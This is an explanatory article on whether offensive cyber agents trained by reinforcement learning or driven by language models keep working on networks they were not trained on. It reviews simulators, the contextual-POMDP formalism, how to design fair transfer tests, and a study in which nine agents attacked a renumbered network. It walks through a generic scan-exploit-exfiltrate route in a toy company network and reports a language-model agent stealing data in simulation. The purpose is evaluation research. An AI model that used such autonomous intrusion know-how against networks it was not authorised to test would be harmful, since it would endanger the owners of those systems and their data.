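# Do offensive cyber agents trained in one network work in another? How to test transfer, and what breaks it

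## What offensive cyber agents are, and what it means for one to transfer

An offensive cyber agent is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to compromise a computer network, such as scanning for machines, exploiting a flaw in one, moving to the next and copying data out. Most agents in the research literature learn by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) inside a simulated network. A newer group uses a pretrained large language model to choose actions. The stated purpose is usually penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises a controlled attack on its own systems to find weak points before a criminal does. Skilled testers are scarce and their work is slow, which is the reason *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2019) gives for trying to automate it.

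An agent transfers when it performs as well on networks it did not train on as on those it did. Many agents do well where they trained and badly elsewhere, but for years most published scores came from the training network itself, which hid this weakness.

### A small network and an intrusion

A host is any machine on a network. Hosts are grouped into subnets, and all the hosts in a subnet can connect to one another. Most hosts run services, which are programs such as a web server or a file share that accept connections from other machines. An attacker gets in through a flaw in a service. A firewall between subnets lets some connections pass and blocks the rest.

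Take a company with six hosts in two subnets:

| Host | Address | Subnet | What can connect to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three office computers | 10.0.1.11 to 10.0.1.13 | Client | Each other |
| Web server | 10.0.2.21 | Server | Office computers and the other servers |
| File server | 10.0.2.22 | Server | Office computers and the other servers |
| Database server, with the customer records | 10.0.2.23 | Server | The other servers only |

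The attacker already controls one office computer and has to copy the customer records to a machine outside the company. This is a simplified version of the data-theft scenario that Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) used for their experiments in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*.

The shortest route takes eight actions. From the office computer, the agent scans the server subnet and finds the web server and the file server. It lists the services on the web server and exploits one to take control of the machine. It then scans from the web server and finds the database server, which the firewall had hidden from the office computer. The agent lists the database server's services, exploits one, searches for the records and sends them out. Moving from one machine to another within a network is called lateral movement. Human testers work in much the same order.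 Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, list the stages as reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation (going from an ordinary account to administrator rights, which the example leaves out) and a written report.

### How an agent learns the route

Reinforcement learning treats the intrusion as a series of choices. The network's state at each step includes which hosts the agent controls, which services run where, and where the records are. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the simulator outputs a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that picks the next action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one whole attempt at the network). Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below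 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full size.

In the experiments of Lukáš and colleagues, an agent received 100 for getting the data out and −1 for each step, with further penalties for failed actions. An episode stopped after 100 steps. The eight-step route therefore earns 92, and an agent that hasn't got the data out by the limit ends near −100.

One way to find a good policy is to learn what each choice is worth. Write Q(s, a) for the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well from there on. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, one for every pair of state and action, and after each step corrects the entry it has just used:

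Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that all entries start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. When the agent first gets the records out by chance, the last step earns 99 (100 for the records minus 1 for the step), and its entry rises to 49.5. The entry for the step before is −0.5, because it reflects only that step's own reward of −1. On the next success, the correction for that earlier step includes the 49.5 from the state that follows, and its entry rises to 24. With repeated successes, value spreads back along the route until the entry for the first scan is close to its true value of 92. The policy takes the action with the highest entry, except for a share of random moves during training to explore.

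The table hinders transfer because each entry covers one specific action. An entry for exploiting the web server at 10.0.2.21, for example, doesn't apply to a web server at another address.

The table also grows too fast to fill. Schwartz shows that if an agent's knowledge of a service on a host can take three values (present, absent or unknown), the number of states grows as 3 to the power of hosts times services. Six hosts and three services already give about 387 million states. For their scenario with eleven hosts, Lukáš and colleagues estimate about 7.8 × 10^17 states and count 1,034 possible actions. A deep Q-network, or DQN, therefore replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a numerical description of the situation and returns estimates of Q. It trains on random batches of stored past steps. Experience in one state now changes the estimates for every state with a similar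 description. Transfer depends on this, but it also causes much of the difficulty, because the designer's choice of description determines which situations the network treats as similar.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A neural network gives each available action a probability, the agent plays a batch of episodes, and training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. (A second network, which trains alongside, supplies the expectation.) A single lucky batch could drag the policy a long way in a bad direction. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, guards against this. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and let A, the advantage, be how much better than expected the action did. PPO maximises the average of

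min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip holds ρ within a narrow band around 1, typically 20 per cent either way, so that a larger change in one update earns nothing extra. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, call PPO the de facto choice for penetration testing by reinforcement learning.

So far the agent has read the state directly, which a real intruder cannot do. At the start of the example, the intruder holds one office computer and has no sign that a database server exists. It finds the database server only after taking over another server. It receives observations, which are fragments of the state, and has to choose its actions based on the history of those observations. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. If the agent could see the full state, it would be a plain Markov decision process. Most of the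 studies that Simon and colleagues reviewed in 2025 nevertheless gave their agents the full state. An agent that sees the full state never has to learn reconnaissance, the skill an intruder needs most in an unfamiliar network.

### From one network to many

Transfer involves more than one network, so the formal problem has to contain more than one. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard way of doing this, and *NASimJax* applies it to penetration testing. A contextual POMDP is a POMDP with one more variable, the context c. At the start of each episode the environment draws c from a distribution p(c), and c then stays fixed until the episode ends. For a cyber agent the context is the network: its hosts and subnets, which of them can reach which, and what each host runs. The six-host company is one value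 of c. Give its machines new addresses, or put the records on the file server, and that is another. The context determines the starting state, how the network responds to actions, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return over all the networks that might come up:

J(π) = Σ p(c) R(π, c)

where the sum runs over networks and R(π, c) is the expected return of the policy in network c.

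In *NASimJax*, the context is hidden from the agent, which has to infer from its scans what kind of network it is in. This can be hard, as an example in *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) shows. It describes two families of networks that differ in whether a further subnet with sensitive machines lies behind the users' computers. A scan from a user's computer that finds nothing new is evidence that the subnet is absent, but it leaves the observation unchanged, so an agent without memory cannot use it.

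In their formalism, Kirk and colleagues assume that the set of actions is the same in every context. This fits computer networks slightly awkwardly, because most actions target a host, so a bigger network offers more of them. Simon and colleagues' 2025 simulator, which generates a new network of five to eight hosts for each episode, keeps the number of actions the same by padding the list with actions that do nothing.

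Distribution shift means that p_train, the distribution of networks an agent trains on, differs from p_test, the distribution it is tested on. The difference can be mild. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels that Kirk and colleagues use as their running example, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range of levels from the same generator. Here p_train gives no weight to levels outside the 200, but the new levels resemble the old ones. A cyber agent faces a much harder test on networks that its training generator could never have produced than on new networks from that generator, though both are tests on unseen networks.

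The generalisation gap measures what the shift costs:

gap = performance on seen networks − performance on unseen networks

Performance can be measured as the return or the win rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. An agent that wins 90 per cent of episodes in seen networks and 30 per cent in unseen ones has a gap of 60 points. A small gap doesn't prove that an agent is skilled, because an agent can do equally badly in both. An agent that picks valid actions at random won 6 per cent of its episodes on the held-out network of Lukáš and colleagues. It learned nothing, so it should do about as badly in the training networks and have a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap to supplement performance on the unseen networks, never to replace it.

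Transfer tests differ in whether the agent may keep learning on the new network. In zero-shot transfer, the agent can scan, remember and react within an episode, but its parameters stay fixed after training. Test-time adaptation allows the parameters to be updated on the new network before scoring begins. One of the agents tested by Lukáš and colleagues had 150 practice episodes on the test network first. In a real intrusion, that would mean 150 rehearsals against the victim's network or a good copy of it, so zero-shot and adapted scores measure different things, even when a table lists them together. Kirk and colleagues argue for zero-shot transfer on practical grounds, because people who have to verify or audit a fixed policy can do so once, whereas they would have to start again after each update.

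An agent therefore transfers from one particular set of networks to another, not to networks in general. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct sets of contexts in which nothing learned in training helps at the test, so any claim of transfer assumes some similarity between the training and test networks, whether or not it is stated.

### The simulators, and the habit of testing on the training network

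Nearly all this work uses simulators because they are fast. Schwartz measured about 17,000 to 126,000 actions per second in a simulator on a laptop, depending on network size. Between two virtual machines running real software on the same laptop, the rate was about four scans per second, and a single exploit took three to five seconds. Reinforcement learning can need millions of steps, so training is very slow on an emulator, which is a whole network of such virtual machines.

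Schwartz's simulator became NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, which *NASimJax* describes as the most widely adopted in the field. NASim models hosts, services and firewalls and leaves out almost everything else. NASimEmu and NASimJax were both developed from it. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim covers the stage after the initial break-in, when an attacker moves from machine to machine. CybORG puts an attacker and a defender in the same network and is used for the CAGE challenges, public competitions for automated defenders. CybORG's designers also described an emulator, but Janisch and colleagues report that the designers never published it and confirmed by email that they had stopped working on it. NetSecGame, the environment of Lukáš and colleagues, shows the agent only what it has discovered so far and identifies machines by their IP addresses, so it is well suited to testing agents when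 the addresses change.

Janisch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers using these simulators commonly trained and tested an agent in the same static network and counted the training steps it needed to find the best route. Kirk and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning as a whole developed this habit on benchmarks such as Atari games, where agents are tested in the environment they trained in, while the rest of machine learning has long kept test data separate.

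Such a test measures whether a learning algorithm can find a way through a given network, and how quickly. That was a reasonable question when nobody knew whether reinforcement learning could do the job. But an agent can pass by memorising eight actions and the addresses that go with them, and get the same score as an agent that has learned to look for servers behind other servers. Researchers have started to test agents on networks they have not seen before. Lukáš and colleagues tabulate eleven recent papers on cyber agents, most of them about defence, and mark eight as including a proper test of this kind. They did not set out to cover the whole literature, and papers that interest researchers of generalisation are more likely than most to include a test on unseen networks.

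### Who relies on the score

A penetration tester who buys an automated tool will use it on clients' networks, each of which is new to the tool. Janisch and colleagues' main argument against the old practice is that a deployed agent starts with little information about how the network is divided, how its hosts are configured or where the sensitive data sits. A high score on one network can therefore persuade a tester to buy a tool that fails at the first client. Worse, the failure may be mistaken for good security, because a tool that can't find a route to the database gives the same report as a capable tool in a properly secured network.

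One agent in the experiments of Lukáš and colleagues won every episode in its five training networks and none in another network that differed only in its addresses. Relying on either result alone could lead an evaluator to overestimate or underestimate how dangerous the agent is. Poor transfer protects unfamiliar networks from the agent as it stands, but it gives much less protection to a network the attacker has already mapped and copied. An attacker who can rehearse on a replica of the target doesn't need transfer, and Lukáš and colleagues describe this as the natural situation for this type of learner.

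A defender trained against a narrow range of attackers learns skills that are partly specific to them. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) trained several automated defenders in CybORG against scripted attackers, then tested them against a less efficient version of one of those attackers, which wasted turns on machines it already held. A simple rule that only restores compromised hosts did better against this clumsier attacker, but five of the six learned defenders did worse. On a scale where 0 is a perfect defence, one learned defender fell from −22.8 to −37.5, while the simple rule improved from −192.6 to −175.2. The learned defenders still scored far better than the rule, but part of their skill was anticipating particular opponents, and their scores against those opponents didn't show this. An attacking agent that has memorised one route through one network would be just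 as predictable as a script, and a defender that stops it every time may have learned only to guard that route.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a 2026 paper on the design of such simulators, accepts fixed attackers for early experiments and debugging but recommends varied and adaptive ones after that. The defender's design also matters. The defenders in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) worked from a graph of the network and were able to take advantage of slower attackers that they had not met in training.

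## Choosing which change in the network to test

An evaluator must first decide what to change between the training networks and the test network, and what to hold fixed, because this determines what a failure means. If only the addresses change, the same attack would still work, so an agent that fails has learned the wrong thing. If the test network has a patch for the flaw the agent relied on, an agent that fails may still have learned an attack that works on networks without the patch.

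### Eight kinds of change

The table orders the common changes by how much of the attacker's task they alter, from least to most. The "best plan" here means the shortest series of actions that reaches the goal for an attacker with a full map of the network.

| What changes | An everyday cause | Does the best plan stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as IP addresses | Two firms merge and one gives up its address range | Yes, with new names for the same machines |
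| Order in which hosts appear | A replacement machine goes to the end of the inventory | Yes |
| Host configuration: ports, operating systems, irrelevant services | The IT team moves a web application to another port | Usually, if the same flaw remains and the same exploit works |
| Number of hosts | The company hires twenty people and buys laptops | Yes, unless a new machine offers a shortcut |
| Connectivity and firewall rules | An administrator opens the firewall for a new reporting tool | Often not |
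| Vulnerabilities present | The monthly security updates arrive | Not if they fix a flaw on the route |
| Goal and starting point | The records move to a new server, or a different employee opens the malicious email | Not if the goal moves; a new start may make no difference |
| A defender who reacts | The company hires a monitoring service | No, the best next action depends on the defender's |

In the six-host company, the shortest attack takes eight actions because the firewall blocks the office computers from reaching the database server. If the machines get new addresses, or twenty laptops join the client subnet, the same eight actions still work. If an administrator lets the office computers reach the database server directly, the attack takes only five actions: scan, list the services, exploit one, search for the records and send them out. Moving the records to the file server also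 shortens the attack to five actions. If the company patches the web server and the file server has a flaw, the attack still takes eight actions, but three of them involve a different machine.

Host configuration is a borderline case. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) count two machines with the same flaw as similar even if the vulnerable product uses a different port, the operating systems differ, different unrelated ports are open, or a scan of the website returns different results. They expect an agent to handle similar machines without further learning. When the flaws differ, they ask only that it adapt quickly. But the simulator also affects which machines count as similar. In NASimJax, the simulator of Simon and colleagues, each exploit works on only one combination of operating system and service, so changing a server's operating system changes the action the agent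 needs.

More hosts can make the agent's job harder even when the best plan stays the same. NASimJax has 16 actions per host in its standard settings, so expanding the network from 16 hosts to 40 raises the number of actions from 256 to 640.

When the defender reacts, no fixed list of actions is reliably best, and a longer route may be better if it sets off fewer alarms. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which either side can be a trained agent, and tests an attacker against defenders not used in its training.

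The change that alters the task least can reduce the agent's performance most, so the order of the table is not an order of difficulty. Kirk and colleagues separate factors that have a natural order, such as the number of hosts, from factors that are only labels, and they rank a label never seen in training as the hardest kind of change to generalise to. An agent trained on networks of 20 and 40 hosts has some basis for handling 30, but training on the address 10.0.1.11 doesn't prepare it for 172.16.5.11 unless it has learned to ignore addresses.

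### When the plan changes but the policy need not

An agent can succeed in a network that requires a different plan, because one policy can carry out different plans depending on what it observes. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose that a good benchmark should allow a single policy to be optimal in every training and test task. They show how a hidden change breaks this principle. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent observes only the position and speed of each joint. It can't tell the strength of gravity from those numbers at one moment, but the best movement depends on it. If the evaluator changes gravity, no policy that reacts only to the current observation can be optimal under both weak and strong gravity. They suggest giving the policy whatever it needs to predict the best action, such as a memory of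 what happened after its earlier actions.

For cyber agents the principle rarely holds exactly, because finding out which network they are in takes actions. Suppose that in half of the test networks only the web server has a flaw, and in the other half only the file server does. The agent can't tell which kind of network it is in until it lists a server's services. Whichever server it tries first, it will waste one action in half of the networks and earn 91 there instead of 92. It loses that point because it doesn't know in advance which server has the flaw, so an evaluator shouldn't count the loss as poor transfer.

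A change of goal needs similar care. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies between tasks, the policy often needs some indication of the goal. An agent that can search a machine for records can discover that they have moved, but it can't discover that the attacker's target has switched from customer records to payroll if nothing in its observations reflects the switch. In that case, we learn little about the agent from its failure.

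### Why renumbering should cost nothing

Pure renumbering is the only change in the table for which theory gives an exact prediction. If the agent's input contains no addresses, and software translates its choice back to the corresponding machine, the agent's expected performance must not change.

The renumbering σ maps a state s to σ(s), the same state with every old address replaced by the new one. It maps an action a to σ(a), the same action aimed at the same machine under its new address. The policy π is frozen.

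1. **The network behaves as before.** Nothing but the labels has changed, so P(σ(s′) | σ(s), σ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(σ(s), σ(a)) = R(s, a), where P is the probability of reaching the next state and R is the reward.
2. **The agent receives the same input.** Its description of the network contains no addresses, so s and σ(s) look identical to it.
3. **The agent makes the same choice.** It picks, say, "list the services of the server I have not yet examined", and the software finds the machine that fits. Hence π(σ(a) | σ(s)) = π(a | s).
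4. **The episodes stay in step.** They start in corresponding states. Corresponding actions then have the same probability, earn the same reward and lead to corresponding states, and this repeats until the end.

Every episode in the old network therefore corresponds to one in the new network with the same probability and return, so V(σ(s)) = V(s), where V is the expected return under π. The same argument applies to an agent with partial observations if the history of its observations replaces the state.

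This is a special case of a known result about symmetry. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) treats problems in which some transformation of states and actions leaves the rewards and transitions unchanged. An optimal policy for a simplified version of such a problem can be "lifted" back to the original, where it is still optimal. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) adds that a lifted policy keeps its value even when it isn't optimal. Trained agents are rarely optimal, but by this second result they should still perform exactly as well after renumbering.

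The prediction is about averages, so measured scores will still differ a little by chance. For an agent that wins about half its episodes, with 500 episodes in each network, a difference of up to about six points can be expected by chance. A larger drop means that one of the conditions failed, so either an identifier is reaching the agent or something else in the network changed too.

Changing addresses can also change the order in which an agent sees machines, which is easy to miss. If a simulator lists machines by address, new addresses shuffle the list, and an agent that reads hosts in fixed positions may find the web server where the file server used to be. Lukáš and colleagues note that renumbering can also reorder the list of valid actions given to a language-model agent, and suggest that this affects which actions the model favours early in an episode.

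Tie-breaking is another way addresses can affect the result. Suppose the web server and the file server look the same to the agent, so its estimates for them are equal, and the program breaks ties by taking whichever comes first. Under the old addresses, the agent always tries the web server. After renumbering, it may always try the file server, which might have no flaw. Picking at random among tied machines removes this effect. Individual episodes then vary more, but the average result is the same in both networks.

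One agent tested by Lukáš and colleagues lost most of its wins on the renumbered network, even though none of its twelve input numbers was an address. By the argument above, either address information must have reached the agent in some hidden way, or the tests being compared must have differed in something besides the addresses.

### A table of addresses after renumbering

An agent that stores what it has learned by address does the opposite. Suppose a Q-learning agent has mastered the six-host network, and its table describes each state by the addresses of the machines it has found and controls. The company then moves the office computers to addresses beginning 172.16.5 and the servers to addresses beginning 172.16.6, and changes nothing else.

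| Point in the attack | Best action in the old network, and its value | Entries after renumbering |
|---|---|---|
| Holds office computer 10.0.1.11 | Scan the server subnet: 92 | None |
| Has found the web and file servers | List services on 10.0.2.21: 93 | None |
| Controls the web server | Scan from 10.0.2.21: 95 | None |
| Controls the database server | Search 10.0.2.23 for the records: 98 | None |

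Every state includes the address of at least one machine that the agent controls, so no state in the new network matches an old one, and each lookup returns the starting value of zero for every action. If the program breaks ties at random, the trained agent behaves exactly like the random agent. If the program picks the first action on the list, the trained agent can do worse than that. Eventually that action will be one that changes nothing, such as a scan the agent has already done. Because the state stays the same, the lookup returns the same zeros, and the agent repeats the scan until it reaches the step limit.

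Reshuffling familiar addresses causes a different failure. If the web server and the file server swap addresses, the opening state stays the same, and the agent correctly scans the server subnet. It then lists the services on 10.0.2.21, as it did in training, but finds a file share instead of a website and has no entries for any state from that point on. An evaluator should therefore report whether the test used new addresses or rearranged old ones, since the agent gets further when the addresses are only rearranged.

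### One change at a time, and then several

Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of episodes in its training networks and 30 per cent in a test network with new addresses, ten more hosts and a patched web server. Any of the three changes, or some combination, could explain the gap. You could hide the addresses, train on larger networks, or train on networks with more varied flaws, but you can't tell from the score which of these fixes are needed. Lukáš and colleagues make this complaint about earlier work on cyber agents, in which network size, the position of the target, the form of the observations and the objective often changed together.

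Some network generators build everything from a single random seed. An evaluator can hold back some seeds for the test, but can't request two networks that differ in just one respect, so they can't isolate the effect of a single change. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that let the researcher set the important factors and leave only the rest to chance.

Changing one network setting can also change other features of the task. In their transfer experiments, Simon and colleagues varied only how densely the subnets connect, and they limit their claims to that factor. But in a sparse network the attacker can't reach some subnets, so the attack involves fewer hosts and tends to be shorter. Nyberg and colleagues made 30 variants of a 37-machine network by leaving out hosts at random. Every host held data that the attacker wanted, so removing hosts also removed goals.

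Changing one thing at a time shows which change makes an agent fail, but it doesn't predict how the agent will cope when several things change together, as they do in a real company. Suppose an agent can recognise the database server by either its address or the port its service uses. It will pass a test that changes only the address and a test that changes only the port, but it won't recognise the server when both change.

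*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested robot-control models on tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. With each of four changes made separately, five models succeeded in 69.6 to 99.2 per cent of attempts. With three combinations of those changes, they succeeded in 9.2 to 12.9 per cent. One model scored 69.6 per cent with one change and 94.2 per cent with another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 66 per cent of attempts with both (0.696 × 0.942), but it succeeded in 12.5 per cent.

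The changes may well interact, but these scores don't establish that. All five models scored close to one in eight on a benchmark with eight test tasks, so the combinations might have made seven of the tasks impossible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that a combined score below the weakest single score doesn't prove an interaction. An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), tests for interaction more directly by measuring how two changes vary together among successful attempts. A negative value indicates that the combination adds difficulty beyond the separate effects.

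Testing every combination of eight kinds of change would take 256 conditions, including the one with no change. The eight single changes and the 28 pairs take only 36, which is manageable in a fast simulator. Testing only single changes and pairs can miss a failure that needs three changes at once, so it makes sense to add a few larger combinations that the intended users are likely to meet.

### Checking that a variant is fair

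A low score counts against an agent only if the agent had a reasonable chance of succeeding in the test network. If an evaluator says that a variant is no harder than the original, an attack should exist in the variant, the shortest attack should be as long as in the original, and a random agent should score the same in both.

Random generation can easily produce a network that nobody could compromise. NASimJax prevents this by repairing its networks, adding as little as possible where something is missing. It ensures that every subnet has at least one host running a vulnerable service, so that an attacker who reaches the subnet can get in. It also gives every target machine at least one vulnerable service and one vulnerable process, so that the attacker can obtain administrator rights. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* relied on manual checking, with six rounds of review and nearly 20,000 recordings of single-change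 variants. Checking is easier in a network simulator, because the evaluator has the full map and can run a search program or a scripted attacker to confirm that a route exists.

The same search finds the length of the shortest attack. Suppose a variant puts one more server between the office computers and the database. The attacker has to scan again, list another machine's services and exploit one of them, so the route grows from eight actions to eleven and the best possible return falls from 92 to 89. The effect on the win rate can be much larger. An agent that needs ten attempts for every useful action finishes the original attack in 80 steps. The longer attack would take 110 steps, which is over the 100-step limit, so the agent would lose even though it is just as skilled as before.

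Running a random agent in both networks reveals differences that the length of the route doesn't, such as a large number of useless actions. The agent has no learned behaviour that a new network could disrupt. Lukáš and colleagues found that its mix of actions looked similar in their seen and unseen networks, and they concluded that any change in the trained agents' behaviour came from the agents themselves. The check needs many episodes, because when a random agent wins about 6 per cent of the time, 500 episodes in each network can produce a difference of three percentage points by chance.

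A test that finds no difference between two scores also doesn't show that they are close. Nyberg and colleagues compared their trained attacker's returns on seen and unseen networks with an equivalence test, which checks whether the true difference is smaller than a set margin. The average returns were −288 and −301, and the test supported a difference of less than their 30-point margin (p = 0.013). An evaluator can apply the same test to the random agent's scores, with a margin fixed in advance.

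A variant can pass all three checks and still require a different attack. Moving the only flaw from the web server to the file server leaves the route at eight actions and doesn't change a random agent's score, but an agent that has memorised the old route will fail. Larger changes often fail the checks by design, since a bigger network gives a random agent more useless actions to try. In that case, the evaluator can report each network's shortest attack and random-agent score beside the trained agent's results, so readers can see how much harder the test network was.

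## Renumbering the addresses: a test that changes nothing else

An agent whose input contains no addresses should do just as well after renumbering. In March 2026 Lukáš and colleagues tested nine agents on a renumbered network in NetSecGame. Four trained agents won fewer episodes there than an agent that acted at random, while a language model with no training on the task won 95 per cent. Lukáš and colleagues conclude that agents fail when they tie what they learn to particular addresses. That explanation fits one of their agents well, but others whose designs removed addresses from the input also did much worse on the new network, so something else probably contributed.

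### The scenario and its rewards

The task is to steal data from a company with eleven hosts, four networks and a firewall. *Configuration*, a documentation page from Stratosphere IPS, the Prague laboratory that develops the simulator, describes a layout of this kind with five client computers, five servers and an outside machine that receives the stolen data. The firewall lets the clients connect to three of the servers and stops the servers from connecting back. Each episode starts from a randomly chosen client and ends when the agent gets the data out or after 100 steps.

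The attacker can take five types of action: scan a network, list a host's services, exploit a service, search a host for data, and copy data to another host. According to Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame Architecture*, an agent can search only hosts it controls, and must control both hosts to copy data between them. An agent that gets stuck at an early stage therefore can't skip to a later one.

With a reward of 100 for success and a penalty of 1 per step, the best possible return is 95, which matches an attack of five actions, one of each type. Lukáš and colleagues also describe a penalty of 10 for failed actions, but according to the simulator's documentation, it applies when an agent doesn't reach its objective. Their results fit the documentation. The MAML agent, for example, won 40 per cent of its episodes and averaged 84.8 steps. If it loses 10 points once for each failed episode, its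 average return should be 40 − 84.8 − 6 = −50.8, which is the published figure.

The six versions of the network use different address ranges. For example, addresses begin with 192.168.1 in one training version and 10.7.43 in another. Agents that needed training trained on five versions, and all nine were tested on the sixth. The layout, rewards and meaning of the actions were supposed to stay the same in all six.

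### Nine agents and their scores

The random agent is the baseline. Two agents are deep Q-networks (DQN), which score each valid action from twelve numbers, such as how many services the agent has found on the target and what share of the known hosts it controls. The single-buffer DQN learns from one store of past steps. The dual-buffer DQN has a second store for steps that made progress, so it trains on them more often. DDQN, or double DQN, adds a slower-changing copy of the network to avoid overestimating values. In this study, it also takes the observation as text, which a language model converts into a list of numbers called an embedding.

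MAML and Reptile are meta-learning agents, trained to find starting parameters that a few updates can adapt to a new network. They use the same twelve numbers as DQN. Concept-based Q-learning keeps an ordinary table of values but describes machines by their role instead of their address. ReAct prompts gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to analyse the situation and then choose an action. The prompt includes the agent's last ten actions and their results. LLM-BERT uses the same model for the analysis, but smaller language models choose the action. Lukáš and colleagues fine-tuned these smaller models on ReAct's logged episodes from the five training networks.

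Only MAML and Reptile could update their parameters on the test network, in 150 practice episodes before scoring began.

| Agent | Win rate, unseen network | Steps per episode | Steps per win | Training | Win rate, seen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.0% | 98.5 | – | None | – |
| Single-buffer DQN | 2.07% | 99.0 | 10.3 | 5,000 episodes | 37.2% while training |
| Dual-buffer DQN | 2.47% or 3.07% | 97.8 | 15.3 | 5,000 episodes | 34.6% while training |
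| DDQN with text embeddings | 0% | 100 | No wins | Until it converged | 100% or 0% |
| Reptile | 2.76% | 98.9 | 58.4 | 100,000 episodes | Unstable while training |
| MAML | 40.0% | 84.8 | 62.0 | 100,000 episodes | 35–42% late in training |
| Concept-based Q-learning | 65.5% | 67.2 | 49.9 | 331,000 episodes | 95% reached in four of five runs |
| LLM-BERT | 51.6% | 57.7 | 29.2 | 13,109 logged actions | 52.2% |
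| ReAct | 95.1% | 31.2 | 27.8 | None | Varied widely |

ReAct won 250 of 263 episodes, which Lukáš and colleagues report as a win rate of 95 ± 22 per cent. Any series of single episodes in which 95 per cent are wins has a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the large spread doesn't support their view that the agent is sensitive to chance. The average is much less uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 92 to 97 per cent. For LLM-BERT, the "± 3.16" in the same table matches the uncertainty in the average over its 250 episodes, so readers can't compare the two spreads.

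LLM-BERT's win rate hardly changed between the seen and unseen networks, but its wins took 29.2 steps on average in the unseen network, up from 12.9 in the seen one, and its average return fell from 12.5 to −6.5. The win rate barely reflected this slowdown because episodes could last 100 steps. The example task in *NetSecGame*, Stratosphere IPS's overview page for the simulator, allows only 25 steps. Under that limit, LLM-BERT would probably have lost many of the episodes it won.

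### Why DDQN failed

The DDQN result has the clearest explanation. Lukáš and colleagues took states from the same network under four address ranges, converted them into embeddings and plotted them with UMAP, a method that tries to place similar points close together on a flat map. The points formed four separate clusters, one for each address range, so two situations that called for the same action were far apart if their addresses differed. The agent had learned what to do in the regions its five training networks occupied, but the sixth network's embeddings fell outside them.

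This isn't surprising, because addresses make up much of NetSecGame's description of a situation. It identifies known and controlled hosts by address, and lists services and data under the address of the machine that holds them. Nothing in an off-the-shelf text encoder would make it ignore the addresses.

Addresses may also have caused a problem at the neural network's output. In one passage, Lukáš and colleagues describe a neural network with a separate output for every action in the game. Most of these actions name a source address and a target address. An output that stood for exploiting the database server in training could stand for something else after renumbering, and a better encoder wouldn't fix that. In another passage, they describe a neural network that scores each pair of state and action embeddings. That design has no fixed outputs, but the addresses would then enter through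 the action embedding as well as the state embedding.

The plot makes the study's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Clusters in a two-dimensional plot can still share structure that a neural network could use, and Lukáš and colleagues didn't retrain the agent with the addresses masked to see whether it recovered.

### Two ways of getting stuck

Lukáš and colleagues also compared how often each agent used each type of action at each step, in seen and unseen networks. They found two patterns of failure.

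In the first, the agent keeps exploring and rarely moves on to the next stage of the attack. In the unseen network, DQN, DDQN and Reptile scanned networks and listed services for most of the episode, and most attempts ran to the step limit. DDQN showed no sustained exploitation or data copying until near the end. Lukáš and colleagues interpret this as a failure of representation, in which the agent no longer recognises the situations that should prompt the next stage.

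In the second, the agent goes through the stages in a sensible order but gets caught in a loop. In 12 of ReAct's 13 losses, the language model kept producing actions the simulator couldn't accept until it used up its allowance of invalid actions, after about 96 steps on average. LLM-BERT's lost episodes averaged 88 steps and contained far more repeated actions than its wins. Lukáš and colleagues classify 110 of its 121 losses under "negative return", which explains little, because an attacker that never gets the data out always ends with a negative return.

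The two failures need different fixes. An agent that no longer recognises its situation needs another way of describing the network, or different training. A program that detects repeated or invalid actions might be enough for an agent caught in a loop.

### A large drop without any addresses

DQN did badly on the renumbered network, even though none of its twelve input numbers is an address. Lukáš and colleagues compared it with a control agent trained for 1,000 episodes on one network and tested on the same network. For the transfer test, they trained for 1,000 episodes on each of five networks and tested on the sixth.

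| Agent | Training networks | Win rate while training | Test network | Win rate when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-buffer DQN | One | 47.6% | Same | 25.2% |
| Single-buffer DQN | Five | 37.2% | New addresses | 2.07% |
| Dual-buffer DQN | One | 51.5% | Same | 35.4% |
| Dual-buffer DQN | Five | 34.6% | New addresses | 2.47% |

The transfer scores are 23 and 33 points below the controls. Lukáš and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle to generalise to unseen networks even without address information. But renumbering alone shouldn't lower the win rate of an agent that receives no addresses, so something else must have caused the drop.

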